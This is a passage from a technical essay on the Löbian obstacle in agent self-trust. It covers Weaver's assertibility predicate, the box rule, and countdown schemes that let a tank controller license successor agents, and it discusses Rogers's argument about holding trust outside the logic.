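For a bounded goal, the licence based on R does not require a weaker theory at each handover. Suppose the successor is deciding whether to start another program c before step 1,000. If c always decides within a fixed time, then "if the successor starts c, the level stays below 100 through step 1,000" is a Δ0 sentence, so reflection for R covers it, and c can use the same theory T and the same list.

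The problem is how much computation the check takes. To evaluate this sentence, the successor has to simulate c up to step 1,000, including every check that c makes. *Embedded Agency* states that agents inside their environment must rely on models that fit within that environment. A complete simulation of a more capable successor may not fit.

If each program in a chain simulates the rest of the chain before handing over at the next step, the work soon becomes unmanageable, even if the programs are all equally capable. The decision at step t takes at least as much work as everything from step t + 1 on. The later programs then do their own work as well, so the total from step t on is at least twice the total from step t + 1 on. Over 1,000 steps, this means the first program does more than 10³⁰⁰ times as much work as the last.

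The parent can avoid the simulations by proving a more general result at the start. The parent lets its successor hand over to an exact copy of itself without a check, provided the copy takes over the current plan. Line 4 of the parent's argument is about the plan, not the program that carries it out, so the induction still holds without changes. One proof in PA covers every chain of copies up to step 1,000, and the last copy uses the same theory as the first. With this rule, R passes the repetition test for bounded goals.

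The simpler successor passes in the same way, because the induction doesn't depend on how a program established that its new plan was safe. In both versions, each copy relies on a plan that the parent or an earlier copy has already evaluated, rather than on another copy's reasoning.

The rule for copies doesn't extend to a successor with a better design, which is the case that matters most for self-improving machines. The parent's proof is about one particular program. If a copy designs an improved program, it might find a short proof that the new program also keeps the level below 100, but under R it would again have to evaluate the claim by simulation.

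The chain also has to stop at the deadline. At step 1,000, the level may be 99 with a pump about to start, and there may be no plan that keeps the tank safe for another 1,000 steps. To approve a chain that renews its plans indefinitely, the parent would have to prove that a safe plan will always be available. That is a claim about every future step, and Δ0 reflection does not supply it.

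## Does an assertibility predicate let an agent act on another agent's proof?

With every predicate so far, the parent had to prove its own action sentence before it could act. Weaver also lets the agent act on the weaker claim that the sentence is assertible, and gives axioms under which another agent's proof is enough to establish that claim.

The method is simplest when the second agent only proves theorems and only the first agent acts. In the tank example, let A be the sentence "with the inlet at its middle setting, the level never exceeds 100". The controller may switch to the middle setting once it has proved A in T. An assistant also searches for proofs in T and reports what it finds, but it cannot access the inlet.

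### Four cases in which the controller ought to be able to act

Weaver describes four situations, most of them adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which an agent knows enough to act by any ordinary standard but has no proof of A:

- **Naturalistic trust.** The assistant reports that it has proved A, so the controller can prove Prov(A), but not A.
- **Reflective trust.** The controller proves Prov(A) by itself, perhaps by describing an algorithm that would write out a proof of A. The proof is astronomically long, so the controller can never run the algorithm to the end.
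- **Reflectively coherent trust.** Write B(n) for "the level at step n is at most 100", so that A is "for every n, B(n)". The controller proves "for every n, Prov(B(n))", but it can't prove A.
- **Disjunctive trust.** The controller proves "A or Prov(A)" without being able to prove either half.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a well-designed theory could avoid the problem of reflectively coherent trust. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the kind considered here can. One can see why by wiring the tank so that the level exceeds 100 at step n exactly when n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T proves "for every n, Prov(B(n))" by cases. If n does not code such a proof, a finite computation verifies B(n), so T proves B(n). If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including B(n). But "for every n, B(n)" is equivalent to the consistency of T, which T doesn't prove.

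In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Weaver gives an example of disjunctive trust. Someone wants to build a spaceship but must first know that it won't blow up. They prove that if the Riemann hypothesis (an unproved conjecture about prime numbers) is true, the ship is safe, and that if the hypothesis is false, a proof of the ship's safety exists. The ship seems to be safe either way, but they have neither a proof that it is safe nor a proof that such a proof exists.

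### Why not let provability license the action?

The obvious repair is to program the controller to accept Prov(A) wherever it accepts A. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the controller acts without proving A. It can now rely on the assistant's report, and on a proof too long to write out.

The wired tank remains a problem because the controller would have to prove that the whole general statement is provable. This amounts to proving Prov(Con(T)), where Con(T) is the statement that T is consistent. But T proves that if Con(T) is provable, so is 0 = 1. So if all of T's theorems are true, T never proves Prov(Con(T)).

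The new criterion also fails to cover "A or Prov(A)", and extending it to accept Prov(Prov(A)) and so on doesn't help. This is not a problem for a Σ1 goal such as the valve test, because T proves A → Prov(A) for Σ1 sentences, so each half of the disjunction leads to Prov(A). But T does not prove this implication for every Π1 sentence, so the controller can be unable to act when its goal is never to overflow.

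A more drastic repair is to ignore provability predicates altogether. The controller would accept any sentence that turns into A when one deletes them, and "A or Prov(A)" would count as "A or A". Weaver rejects this because deletion can turn a theorem into a falsehood. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent:

Prov(Con(PA)) → Prov(0 = 1)

Deleting the two provability predicates leaves Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which means that PA is inconsistent. It is equivalent to the claim that the earlier controller, which runs the valve test only at a step that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, will eventually run the test. An agent that ignored provability predicates could therefore approve a controller that waits forever.

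Adding a truth predicate to T would instead let the controller reason that A is either true, or provable and therefore true. But a truth predicate that applies to every sentence of its own language leads to a contradiction. With a restricted one, the controller can trust only proofs in the original theory, which excludes an assistant's proofs that use the truth predicate.

### Axioms for assertibility

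Weaver takes the term "assertible" from philosophy. Assertibility requires a perfect rational justification, which in mathematics is a proof. Here a proof means an argument that compels acceptance, and it need not be a derivation in any particular formal system.

No formal system seems to capture this notion, as Weaver (2015), in *A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency*, explains. If we know that a system is sound, we can also assert its consistency, which the system doesn't prove. If we don't know that it is sound, its proofs do not entitle us to assert their conclusions. So □, the symbol for "is assertible", is not a provability predicate in the sense of the earlier sections. It does not have to hold of exactly the theorems of T, and Weaver does not define it in arithmetic. He adds it to the language as a new symbol that applies to the code numbers of sentences, including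 sentences that contain □, and gives it these axioms:

- **Or:** □(A or B) ↔ (□A or □B).
- **And:** □(A and B) ↔ (□A and □B).
- **Some:** if □A(n) for some n, then □(for some n, A(n)).
- **Every:** □(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, □A(n).
- **Implication:** □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **Capture:** A → □A.

He leaves out **release**, □A → A. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") and the inference from "not not A" to A. The negation ¬A is short for A → 0 = 1.

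*The semantic conception of proof* (Weaver, 2011) justifies most of these axioms from the idea that anyone who has a proof must be able to recognise it as one. A proof of A therefore also proves that A is provable, which gives capture. The axioms for "and" and implication hold because one can combine two proofs into one.

The axiom for "every" needs a stronger assumption, that proofs can be countably infinite. A single proof of "for every n, A(n)" covers each n, but the converse requires combining infinitely many proofs. Weaver gives the example of a program that takes positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, computes aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and verifies that they differ. By Fermat's last theorem, the program succeeds for every input and so produces a proof of every instance, but nobody would accept the program as a proof of Fermat's last theorem. All its outputs taken together would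 be a proof if infinite proofs were allowed. So □A can hold because of an argument that no controller could store.

Weaver objects that release would be circular, although it looks as plausible as capture because whatever we can assert with perfect justification ought to be true. As an axiom, release would guarantee that every proof has a true conclusion, including the proofs that use release. Capture also gives necessitation, so the limit from necessitation excludes release too.

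Weaver doubts excluded middle for a similar reason. If two supposed proofs each depend on the other for their validity, "A is assertible" may have no definite truth value. But he keeps excluded middle for purely arithmetical sentences, so either the level exceeds 100 at some step or it never does. Capture then implies that one of these two sentences is assertible, even if T proves neither. Weaver's 2015 slides present capture as an expression of the constructivist view that there are no unknowable facts.

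Weaver anticipates the reasonable objection that such an idealised notion may not mean anything definite, and answers that the best defence is a precise set of axioms. Another response is to define assertibility explicitly. Kornell (2017), in *On sequents of Σ formulas*, follows Weaver but works in set theory. He counts a sentence as assertible if one can derive it in an intuitionistic logic with infinitely long formulas, using the axioms of a fixed theory and all true Σ sentences (a set-theoretic counterpart of Σ1 sentences). A Σ sentence is then assertible exactly when it is true, so both capture and release hold for these sentences. Kornell's results are in draft notes, and he writes that some details need more attention.

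### A sentence that denies its own assertibility

The sentence δ from the limit on reflection, with □ as the predicate, is a good test of the axioms. Call it L, so that L ↔ ¬□L. Its meaning is "I am not assertible". The axioms prove each of the following:

1. L → ¬□L, by the choice of L.
2. L → □L, by capture.
3. ¬L, from 1 and 2.
4. □¬L, from 3 by capture.
5. □L → □(0 = 1), from 4 by the axiom for implication, because ¬L is L → 0 = 1.

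Line 5 shows only that if L is assertible, so is 0 = 1. Inferring ¬□L would also require the plausible assumption that a sentence and its negation can't both be assertible. A contradiction would then follow, because ¬□L is equivalent to L, which line 3 refutes.

With release, the contradiction is immediate. Release for L is □L → L, and with line 3 it gives ¬□L.

Excluded middle causes a different problem, which is that it makes assertibility useless without contradicting any of the axioms. By the choice of L, line 3 is equivalent to ¬¬□L. Classical logic would turn this into □L, and line 5 would then give □(0 = 1). Every sentence follows from 0 = 1, so by capture and the axiom for implication, every sentence would be assertible, and an agent that acts on assertibility could do anything.

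The axioms also refute the claim that no falsehood is assertible. If ¬□(0 = 1) held, line 5 would give ¬□L, which is L, and line 3 refutes L. So ¬¬□(0 = 1) is a theorem. Classically, this means that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver reads it constructively, to mean that we can't rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. In the 2015 slides he calls the situation a tightrope, because anyone who assumes that falsehoods are not provable can prove a falsehood, and the way to avoid this is not to make the assumption.

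### A theory that proves its own theorems assertible

The controller needs to infer □A from "the assistant has proved A". Capture does not allow this inference, because it starts from A, and the controller has only Prov(A). Weaver therefore builds a larger theory in which one can reason about all of the theory's own proofs at once.

Let T be a theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. The larger theory T□ has the following main axioms:

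- the axioms of T, including excluded middle for arithmetical sentences
- induction and the axioms of intuitionistic logic for all formulas, including those that contain □
- the axioms for □.

A program can determine whether a number codes one of these axioms, so there is an arithmetical formula Ax(x) for "x codes a main axiom". T□ has one further axiom, the jump axiom:

For every x, if Ax(x), then □(x).

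Even without the jump axiom, T□ can use capture to prove that each main axiom individually is assertible. The jump axiom says this of all of them in one statement, which T□ needs to reason about an arbitrary proof. The jump axiom is not one of the main axioms, so it does not refer to itself, and T□ proves it assertible by capture.

Weaver's Theorem 3.1 has two parts. T□ proves its own *assertible soundness*: for every sentence A, if T□ proves A, then □A. It also proves its own *assertible consistency*, □Con(T□). The proof of assertible soundness follows an arbitrary proof in T□ line by line:

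1. Every axiom is assertible. This follows from the jump axiom for the main axioms and from capture for the jump axiom.
2. The only rule of inference is modus ponens, and it preserves assertibility. If □A and □(A → B), the axiom for implication gives □B.
3. By induction on the length of the proof, every line is assertible, including the last.

Weaver allows only sentences without free variables in proofs, so his version of modus ponens also goes from "for every n, A(n)" and "for every n, A(n) → B(n)" to "for every n, B(n)". The second step handles this form by using the axiom for "every" to go from the general statements to their instances for each number and back.

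Replacing "assertible" with "true" gives the standard argument that a theory with true axioms proves only truths. T□ can't express that argument because it has no truth predicate for its own language.

T□ proves its own assertible consistency, □Con(T□). Let C(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T□". By the same two cases as for the wired tank, T□ proves "for every n, Prov(C(n))", where Prov now means provability in T□. Assertible soundness then gives "for every n, □C(n)", and the axiom for "every" turns this into □(for every n, C(n)), which is □Con(T□).

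This doesn't violate Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because T□ proves that its consistency is assertible, not that it is consistent, and it would need release to infer the second from the first. The proof also works for any T, even one with false axioms, so it is no evidence that T is trustworthy. The same is true of the consistency proofs for Mostowski's and Feferman's predicates.

In his 2011 papers, Weaver did allow release as a rule of inference, which lets one infer A from a proof of □A. The rule is weaker than the axiom, since it applies only to what one has already proved. But T□ can't have the rule and keep Theorem 3.1, because it would then prove its own consistency from □Con(T□). Weaver leaves the rule out because, if a proof used it k times, the argument for assertible soundness would yield A with k + 1 boxes in front instead of □A.

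### The box rule

Both agents now reason in T□, and Weaver adds a rule about what the controller may act on. According to the *box rule*, whenever a sentence A licenses an action, □A licenses it too. The controller can then act in all four cases:

- **The assistant has proved A.** The controller proves Prov(A) from the assistant's program and its report. Assertible soundness gives □A.
- **The proof is too long to write out.** The controller has again proved Prov(A), and it gets □A in the same way.
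- **Every instance is provable.** From "for every n, Prov(B(n))", assertible soundness gives "for every n, □B(n)". The axiom for "every" then gives □(for every n, B(n)), which is □A.
- **A or Prov(A).** If A holds, capture gives □A. If Prov(A) holds, assertible soundness gives □A.

The same argument applies if the assistant reasons in T or PA, because its proofs are also proofs in T□. It doesn't apply if the assistant reasons in a stronger theory, because T□'s guarantee covers only T□'s own theorems.

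The disjunction is the clearest example of what □ adds to provability. With Prov, the controller could go from A to Prov(A) only when A was Σ1, whereas Capture lets it go from A to □A for every sentence A.

Feferman's predicate gave reflection for Π1 sentences but not the step from an ordinary proof of a sentence to the predicate holding of it. By contrast, T□ proves Prov(A) → □A for every sentence A but lacks □A → A. Weaver lets the controller act on □A without deriving A, so the controller may act on a sentence it never proves.

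A rule this generous might license too much, and Weaver tests it on the theorem that caused trouble for deletion, Prov(Con(PA)) → Prov(0 = 1). To license what Con(PA) → 0 = 1 licenses, T□ would have to prove □(Con(PA) → 0 = 1). Two obstacles prevent this derivation:

- Assertible soundness leads from Prov to □ but not back. One can weaken the conclusion to □(0 = 1), but replacing the premise with □Con(PA) would make the implication stronger.
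- Even □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1) would not be enough, because the axiom for implication doesn't allow one to move an implication inside the box.

In any case, the replacement in the premise would make 0 = 1 assertible. Since T□ contains PA, the assertible consistency of T□ yields □Con(PA), and □(0 = 1) would then follow immediately.

Deleting □ is no safer than deleting Prov. *Reasoning about constructive concepts* (Weaver 2011) gives an example from a consistent system with similar axioms. Let R be the concept "concept that does not provably fall under itself". The system proves that R does not fail to fall under itself. It also proves that if R falls under itself, a falsehood is provable. Deleting "provable" from the second theorem would turn it into the claim that R does not fall under itself, which contradicts the first.

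The box rule also applies to sentences that already begin with □, so □□A, □□□A and so on license the same action as A. But suppose the assistant announces "A" whenever it has proved A with some number of boxes in front, without reporting the number. The controller then knows only that A with k boxes is assertible for some k. The axioms don't let it infer that A is assertible with any particular number of boxes, so it has no licence to act. The assistant therefore has to report exactly which sentence it proved.

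### What Weaver's later systems keep and change

Weaver's 2015 slides give a shorter version of the axioms, which keeps capture, the axioms for "and" and implication, and the step from "for every n, □A(n)" to □(for every n, A(n)), with another axiom in place of the jump axiom. The remaining box axioms follow from these, except the step from □(A or B) to "□A or □B", which is one half of the axiom for "or". None of the four solutions uses that step. For "A or Prov(A)", the controller shows separately that A and Prov(A) each lead to □A.

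In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) combines assertibility with two further predicates, "is true" and "is meaningful". He argues that a sentence about its own truth may have no clear meaning, so he restricts capture to meaningful sentences. This restriction doesn't affect the controller, since sentences about a tank are meaningful, and he takes every statement of the form □A to be meaningful as well. He also limits the axiom for "every" to cases where the values form a set, which includes the natural numbers but excludes the collection of all sets.

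The paper still rejects release, on the grounds that nothing guarantees that our growing stock of axioms will remain consistent. Weaver has also become more cautious about the rule form of release. In 2011 he included it among the general principles for □, but in 2025 he accepts it only in special settings, because using it everywhere would again assume that every proof of □A supplies a proof of A. He restates the result that PA with an assertibility predicate proves its own assertible soundness and assertible consistency. The box rule therefore still works in all four cases.

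A second paper, *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025), presents a small system called ATM and proves it consistent. ATM has no quantifiers, no arithmetic and no jump axiom, so it can't express Theorem 3.1 or the case in which every instance is provable. It is meant to show that the three predicates can apply to sentences about themselves without contradiction. Capture is conditional in ATM: if A is meaningful, then A → □A is assertible.

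ATM proves the same two facts about L as before, that L is not unassertible and that if L is assertible, so is 0 = 1. Similarly, ATM proves that the classical liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", is not meaningless, and that if it is meaningful, 0 = 1 is assertible.

In both 2025 papers, a meaningful sentence is equivalent to the statement that it is true. Neither paper discusses agents, and this equivalence does not revive the idea of handling "A or Prov(A)" with a truth predicate. If a consistent theory containing PA proved that all its own theorems about the tank are true, it would have ordinary reflection for every sentence about the tank. Löb's theorem rules that out, so the controller would still have to act on □A.

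## What does a licence based on assertibility guarantee?

Under the box rule, a controller may act on □A ("A is assertible") without proving A. This is safe only if the theory T□ never proves □A for a false action sentence A. T□ cannot prove this about itself, but Weaver proves it from outside T□, assuming that all the axioms of T are true.

### A model in which everything is assertible

The predicate □ may be meaningless. Take any model of T (a structure in which the axioms of T hold) and let □ hold of every number in it. Every sentence is then assertible, including 0 = 1. Weaver points out that the result is a model of T□. The axioms for □ and the jump axiom hold trivially because they never require any sentence to be unassertible. Induction for formulas that contain □ also holds, because □(x) is equivalent to x = x, so each such formula is equivalent to an ordinary arithmetical one.

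If T is consistent, it has a model, so T□ has one too and is also consistent. But 0 = 1 is assertible in at least one model of T□, so T□ cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. A designer can't add ¬□(0 = 1) as an axiom either, because the sentence L, which denies its own assertibility, already led to a proof of ¬¬□(0 = 1), and the theory would become inconsistent.

The theorem □Con(T□), "my consistency is assertible", now looks much weaker, because "my inconsistency is assertible" also holds in this model.

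One can get more from this model than Weaver does. Take any proof in T□ and replace □(t) with t = t throughout. The result is easy to turn into a proof in T. Two things follow:

- T□ proves an arithmetical sentence only if T already proves it.
- For an arithmetical sentence A, T□ proves □A → A only if T proves A, because the replacement turns □A → A into "t = t → A".

Löb's theorem puts the same limit on ordinary provability, so □ fails the reflection test for exactly the same action sentences as Prov. A controller that acted only on proofs of A would gain nothing from adding □. All the gain comes from the box rule, and whether that gain is safe depends on which sentences of the form □A the theory proves.

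### Why no false sentence gets a box

The model shows that T□ can't rule out □(0 = 1), but not that T□ proves □(0 = 1). This difference is what matters for an agent that acts on proofs.

If T is sound, meaning that its axioms are true of the natural numbers, then by Weaver's Theorem 3.2, T□ does not prove any false arithmetical sentence A, either alone or with any finite number of boxes in front. The theorem has to cover every finite number of boxes because the box rule does. In the tank example, "if the inlet is fully open, the level never exceeds 100" is false, so the controller never gets a licence to open the inlet fully based on that sentence, however many boxes are in front of it.

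The proof builds a growing series of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, whose members count as false:

- An equation between two numerical terms is in every set if its two sides have different values.
- □A is in Fᵢ if A is in the previous set, Fᵢ₋₁. F₀ contains no sentence of the form □A.
- "A and B" is in Fᵢ if either part is, and "A or B" if both are. "For every n, A(n)" is in Fᵢ if some instance is, and "for some n, A(n)" if all instances are.
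- A → B is in Fᵢ if there is a stage, i or earlier, at which B is in the set and A is not.

The arithmetical sentences in F₀ are exactly the false ones, and later stages add no more arithmetical sentences. Each box put in front of a false sentence delays its appearance by one stage.

| Sentence | First stage at which it counts as false |
|---|---|
| 0 = 1 | 0 |
| □(0 = 1) | 1 |
| □□(0 = 1) | 2 |
| 0 = 1 → □(0 = 1), an instance of capture | never |
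| □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, an instance of release | 0 |
| □(0 = 1) or ¬□(0 = 1), an instance of excluded middle | 1 |

Capture could count as false only if some set contained □A but not A. This can't happen, because □A enters after A and the sets never shrink. Release fails at stage 0, where 0 = 1 is in the set and □(0 = 1) is not. This instance of release can also be written as ¬□(0 = 1), so that sentence enters at stage 0 too. When □(0 = 1) enters at stage 1, both halves of the last sentence in the table count as false. So the construction works for Weaver's axioms but would fail if he added release or excluded middle for □.

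The rest of the proof takes four steps:

1. No axiom of T□ is ever in any of the sets. The axioms of T are true, so they stay out. Weaver calls the check of the other axioms tedious but straightforward. The jump axiom, for instance, could enter only after one of the main axioms had entered.
2. Modus ponens never leads to a sentence that counts as false. Suppose A and A → B are in none of the sets, but B is in Fⱼ. Then at stage j, B is in the set and A is not, which puts A → B in the set, contrary to the assumption.
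3. So no theorem of T□ is in any of the sets.
4. A false arithmetical sentence is in F₀, and the same sentence with k boxes is in Fₖ. None of them is a theorem.

When T is sound, this means that under the box rule the controller can't act on any false arithmetical sentence. By assertible consistency, T□ proves □Con(T□), so the controller can act on Con(T□), a true sentence that T does not prove.

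### What a single false axiom does

Soundness enters the proof at step 1, and mere consistency would not be enough. Weaver's example takes T to be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, so T□ is too. T□ nevertheless proves each of the following:

1. PA proves 0 = 1, by the extra axiom.
2. T□ proves 0 = 1, because T□ contains PA.
3. □(0 = 1), from 2 by assertible soundness.

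The box rule then licenses anything that 0 = 1 would license. As before, □(0 = 1) also makes every other sentence assertible, so the controller may send any command, including the one that floods the tank.

The box rule makes the false axiom far more dangerous. A consistent theory that contains PA has no false Π1 theorems, so if the goal is that the tank never overflows, a controller that acts only on plain proofs in this T never acts on a false action sentence. With the box rule, the same controller can flood the tank. For Π1 goals, then, the designer of a plain controller needs to assume only that T is consistent, but a designer who uses the box rule must assume more. The difference is smaller for the valve test, because even without the box rule, this T proves that a controller will run the test when it never will.

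The theorem □(0 = 1) is not a contradiction, so a search for contradictions in T□ would miss it. A designer could instead use Theorem 3.2 in reverse. If T□ proves □(0 = 1), or the same sentence with more boxes, then T has a false axiom. The controller could look for such proofs in the background and stop using the box rule if it found one. This safeguard is not in Weaver's paper. If the false axiom is "PA is inconsistent", the search would finish quickly, since the proof takes three lines. In general there is no way to know how long the search must run, and the controller may already have flooded the tank before the search finds a proof.

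### The designer has the guarantee and the controller does not

Accepting Theorem 3.2 requires reasoning in a theory stronger than T□, because the theorem's conclusion includes the claim that T□ does not prove 0 = 1. This claim is Con(T□), which T□ cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The construction also starts from the set of all false arithmetical sentences, which Tarski showed no formula of arithmetic can define.

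How much stronger the outside theory must be depends on T. If T is PA, ordinary set theory is enough, because it proves that the axioms of PA are true. Weaver expects a version of the theorem to hold when the base theory is set theory, if inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove they exist.

A designer who accepts T as sound therefore has a guarantee that the controller will never act on a false action sentence. The controller itself has only a proof of □A, and it acts on that proof because its designer wrote the box rule into its program. To show that the rule is safe, it would need to infer A from □A, which it can do only where T proves A anyway.

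I don't think this is as odd as it sounds, because a plain controller is in much the same position.

The agent moves the inlet after proving A, but T does not prove that its own theorems are true, so the rule "act on what T proves" also rests on the designer's confidence in T. Weaver describes a similar kind of acceptance in his discussion of release as a rule of inference. Someone who accepts a system without release can go on to accept proofs that use it once, then twice, and so on. In his view, proofs of A, □A and □□A all express trust in the content of A.

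Still, a plain controller that has proved A can use A as a premise in any later proof, while a controller that has only □A can't. Suppose the controller with only □A must decide whether to open a second valve, which is safe as long as the first tank never overflows. From □A it can derive that opening the valve is assertibly safe, and the box rule lets it open the valve. But it couldn't pass this conclusion to a machine that accepts only plain proofs. Everything the controller derives from □A is also boxed, which does no harm among machines that all follow the box rule.

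### Can an agent hold its trust outside the logic?

If even a plain controller relies on confidence it can't prove, perhaps no agent needs such a proof. Morgan Rogers takes this view in the LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*.

Rogers starts from the premise that formulas have no meaning of their own. A sentence is about a tank only because a "semantic map" outside the logic connects its symbols to the tank. Whether provable sentences are true depends on this map as well as on the rules of inference. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* gives the example of a chess program that lacks the castling rule and so reaches false conclusions about the game, even though its logic is very simple. On this view, Löb's theorem is an obscure way of arriving at David Hume's problem of induction, that pure logic can't justify our expectations about the world.

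People still act on their reasoning, and Rogers concludes that any agent that does so must believe, outside its logic, that what it proves will hold in its environment. This belief doesn't depend on who found the proof, so the agent can accept a proof from a faster subordinate as readily as one of its own. The agent is less than certain of the belief, and it revises its logic, its semantic map or its confidence when predictions fail. Rogers agrees that the belief can't become an axiom about the whole system, since by Löb's theorem the system would then be inconsistent.

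The commenter objects that the belief either changes what the agent does or it doesn't. If it does, the agent now uses a stronger system, L′, which consists of its original logic, L, and the claim that L is sound. L′ is reasonable if L is sound, but it supports trust only in agents that use L, so an agent that uses L′ can't trust another that does the same, including its own future self. If the belief changes nothing, the agent is the one that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff analysed, and their proofs apply unchanged. The commenter repeatedly asks for a design in which the belief has some effect, and observes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's solutions change the conditions for acting as well as the logic.

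Rogers replies that both agents can hold L′ as long as they accept only proofs in L, because the parent then needs to trust only L. Rogers also argues that a definition of trust is bad if it implies that agents can't trust themselves. The commenter takes trust to mean being willing to hand over a critical task, and a parent that may act only on proofs in L can't license that handover. The commenter later conceded that insisting on a definition that forces the obstacle was a mistake, but still didn't understand Rogers's alternative.

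Rogers better explains where confidence in a logic comes from, but the commenter is right about the parent's decision. The parent starts its successor only if it has a proof of "start → G", so a belief that appears in neither that proof nor the action criterion does not affect whether the successor runs. If the assistant only proves theorems, a designer can easily give the belief an effect by programming the controller to accept reports of proofs in T. This rule is the licence based on ordinary provability, which still fails for the wired tank and for "A or Prov(A)".

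### Where the dispute touches the box rule

Weaver's proposal meets the commenter's request because the box rule is a definite change in the conditions for acting. It is also consistent with Rogers's point that trust can't simply become an axiom, because it leaves □A → A out of the theory and puts the trust in the rule for using the theory's conclusions.

The objection about L′ applies only partly to T□. T□ proves that all its own theorems are assertible, not just those of some weaker theory, so a controller can use the work of an assistant that reasons exactly as it does. The step down to a weaker theory returns when the guarantee concerns truth rather than assertibility. The designer's theory proves that T□ never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, but it can't prove its own consistency, so a designer who wanted the same assurance about that theory would need an even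 stronger one.

The commenter also distinguishes the principles an agent acts on from those it explicitly endorses, and argues that the two can't coincide in a consistent agent built on logic. Weaver's controller comes closer than most. It endorses every theorem of T□ as assertible, but it can't endorse as truth-preserving the rule that takes it from assertibility to action. If the controller only has to run the tank, its designer can endorse that rule instead. But a controller that must decide whether to start another machine with the same rule has to endorse the rule on its own, and it can reason only in T□.

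## Can assertibility license successors that act, without end?

Unlike an assistant that only proves theorems, a successor acts on its own judgements, and the parent has to approve all of them in advance. Weaver considers avoiding this problem by never letting the successor act. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean barring it from changing certain parts of its own code.

The box rule is not enough if the successor acts. Suppose the parent and successor both reason in T□ and follow the rule. The parent can infer only that G will hold with some number of boxes in front, which does not license the successor. The successor can't report that number, as an assistant could, because the parent must decide before the successor has proved anything.

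### Counting down from nine

Weaver proposes fixing the number of boxes beforehand and lowering it by one at each handover. In the example he gave Muehlhauser, the first agent accepts nine boxes, its successor eight, the next seven, and so on. Here □[k]G means the goal G with k boxes in front. If the controllers are C₉, C₈, …, C₀, then Cₖ may take an action b only if it has a proof in T□ of takes(b) → □[k]G. C₀ needs a proof of takes(b) → G, with no box.

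To start C₈, C₉ must prove start → □[9]G. It can do so in T□ as follows, where takes(b) refers to C₈:

1. start → (takes(b₁) or … or takes(bₖ)). Once started, C₈ takes one of its possible actions.
2. takes(b) → Prov(takes(b) → □[8]G), for each b. This comes from reading C₈'s program.
3. takes(b) → □(takes(b) → □[8]G), from 2 by assertible soundness.
4. takes(b) → □(takes(b)), by capture.
5. takes(b) → □[9]G, from 3 and 4 by the axiom for implication.
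6. start → □[9]G, from 1 and 5.

In the original argument, the parent got stuck because it could not infer A(b) from "A(b) is provable". Here it infers □[9]G from "□[8]G is provable". □[9]G is weaker than □[8]G but sufficient for C₉.

Line 1 is an assumption that could fail, since C₈ might search forever without finding a licence for any action. Weaver suggests giving the successor a brute-force method to fall back on, or defining the goal so that an exhaustive search that finds nothing counts as acceptable. In the tank example, the parent could supply a plain proof that closing the inlet permanently is safe. Capture turns this into a proof with eight boxes, so C₈ always has at least one licensed action.

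If all the axioms of T are true, the designer can conclude from Theorem 3.2 that the countdown is safe. Suppose Cₖ takes action b. Then takes(b) is a true decidable sentence, so T proves it. Combining that proof with the licence gives a proof of □[k]G in T□. By the theorem, T□ proves an arithmetical sentence with k boxes in front only if the sentence itself is true. So G is true, whether G is the 1,000-step goal, the goal of never overflowing or the valve test.

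The countdown ends at C₀. The derivation would give it start → □G, but it needs start → G. C₀ can start another controller only if it proves for itself that each of that controller's possible actions is safe. Otherwise it has to do the job itself.

The designer can start the countdown much higher than nine. The number 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few characters to write, and a countdown from it would last more than 10⁸³ years at a billion handovers a second. The descending theories T₇, T₆, … could also start that high, but in that sequence each successor can prove less than its parent. In the countdown, all the controllers reason in T□, and only the action criterion becomes stricter.

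### Ordinary provability can count down too

The countdown does not need assertibility as long as actions are decidable. If we replace every □ with Prov and have all the controllers reason in T, line 2 already has the form line 3 was needed to supply. Line 4 holds because T proves that true decidable sentences are provable, and line 5 is D2. If all theorems of T are true, the controllers still act only when G is true. Weaver does not point this out, but he had suggested a simpler scheme of the same kind for assistants, in which an agent accepts a proof that an action is safe, a proof that its safety is provable, and so on.

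Weaver presented his ideas at a workshop in December 2013 (MIRI, *7 new technical reports and a new paper*, 2013). *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (Fallenstein, 2013) discusses the simpler scheme and explains why it makes sense to keep count. Suppose a young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. She heard it from her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does and states only what has been proved. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Each has checked that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

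Fallenstein concludes that some quantity must decrease along the chain and reach zero at a person who did the proof. That quantity is mathematical strength in the descending theories and the number of times "it is provable that" occurs in Weaver's scheme. If one prover announces a theorem with the number 1,584, a second prover that relies on the first must announce at least 1,585. Going back that many steps leads to the original proof, with no change in mathematical strength.

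### A count that never reaches zero

Weaver also wants a chain of agents with no last member. He adds infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … to the base theory, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. This gives the theory T*, and adding an assertibility predicate as before gives T*□. The agents M₁, M₂, M₃, … all reason in T*□, and Mᵢ may take action b only if it has proved takes(b) → □[κᵢ]G.

Writing out κ₁ boxes is impossible but also unnecessary, because a program can compute the code number of "G with x boxes in front" from x. Since □ applies to code numbers, □[x]G is a single formula containing the variable x.

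M₁ needs two premises about M₂: once started it will take some action, and it takes an action only after proving that the action leads to □[κ₂]G. Weaver derives the licence in T*□ like this:

1. start → for some b, takes(b) and Prov(takes(b) → □[κ₂]G), by the two premises.
2. start → for some b, takes(b) and □(takes(b) → □[κ₂]G), from 1 by assertible soundness.
3. start → □(for some b, takes(b) and (takes(b) → □[κ₂]G)), from 2 by capture and the axioms for "and" and "some".
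4. start → □(□[κ₂]G), because the sentence inside the box in line 3 implies □[κ₂]G.
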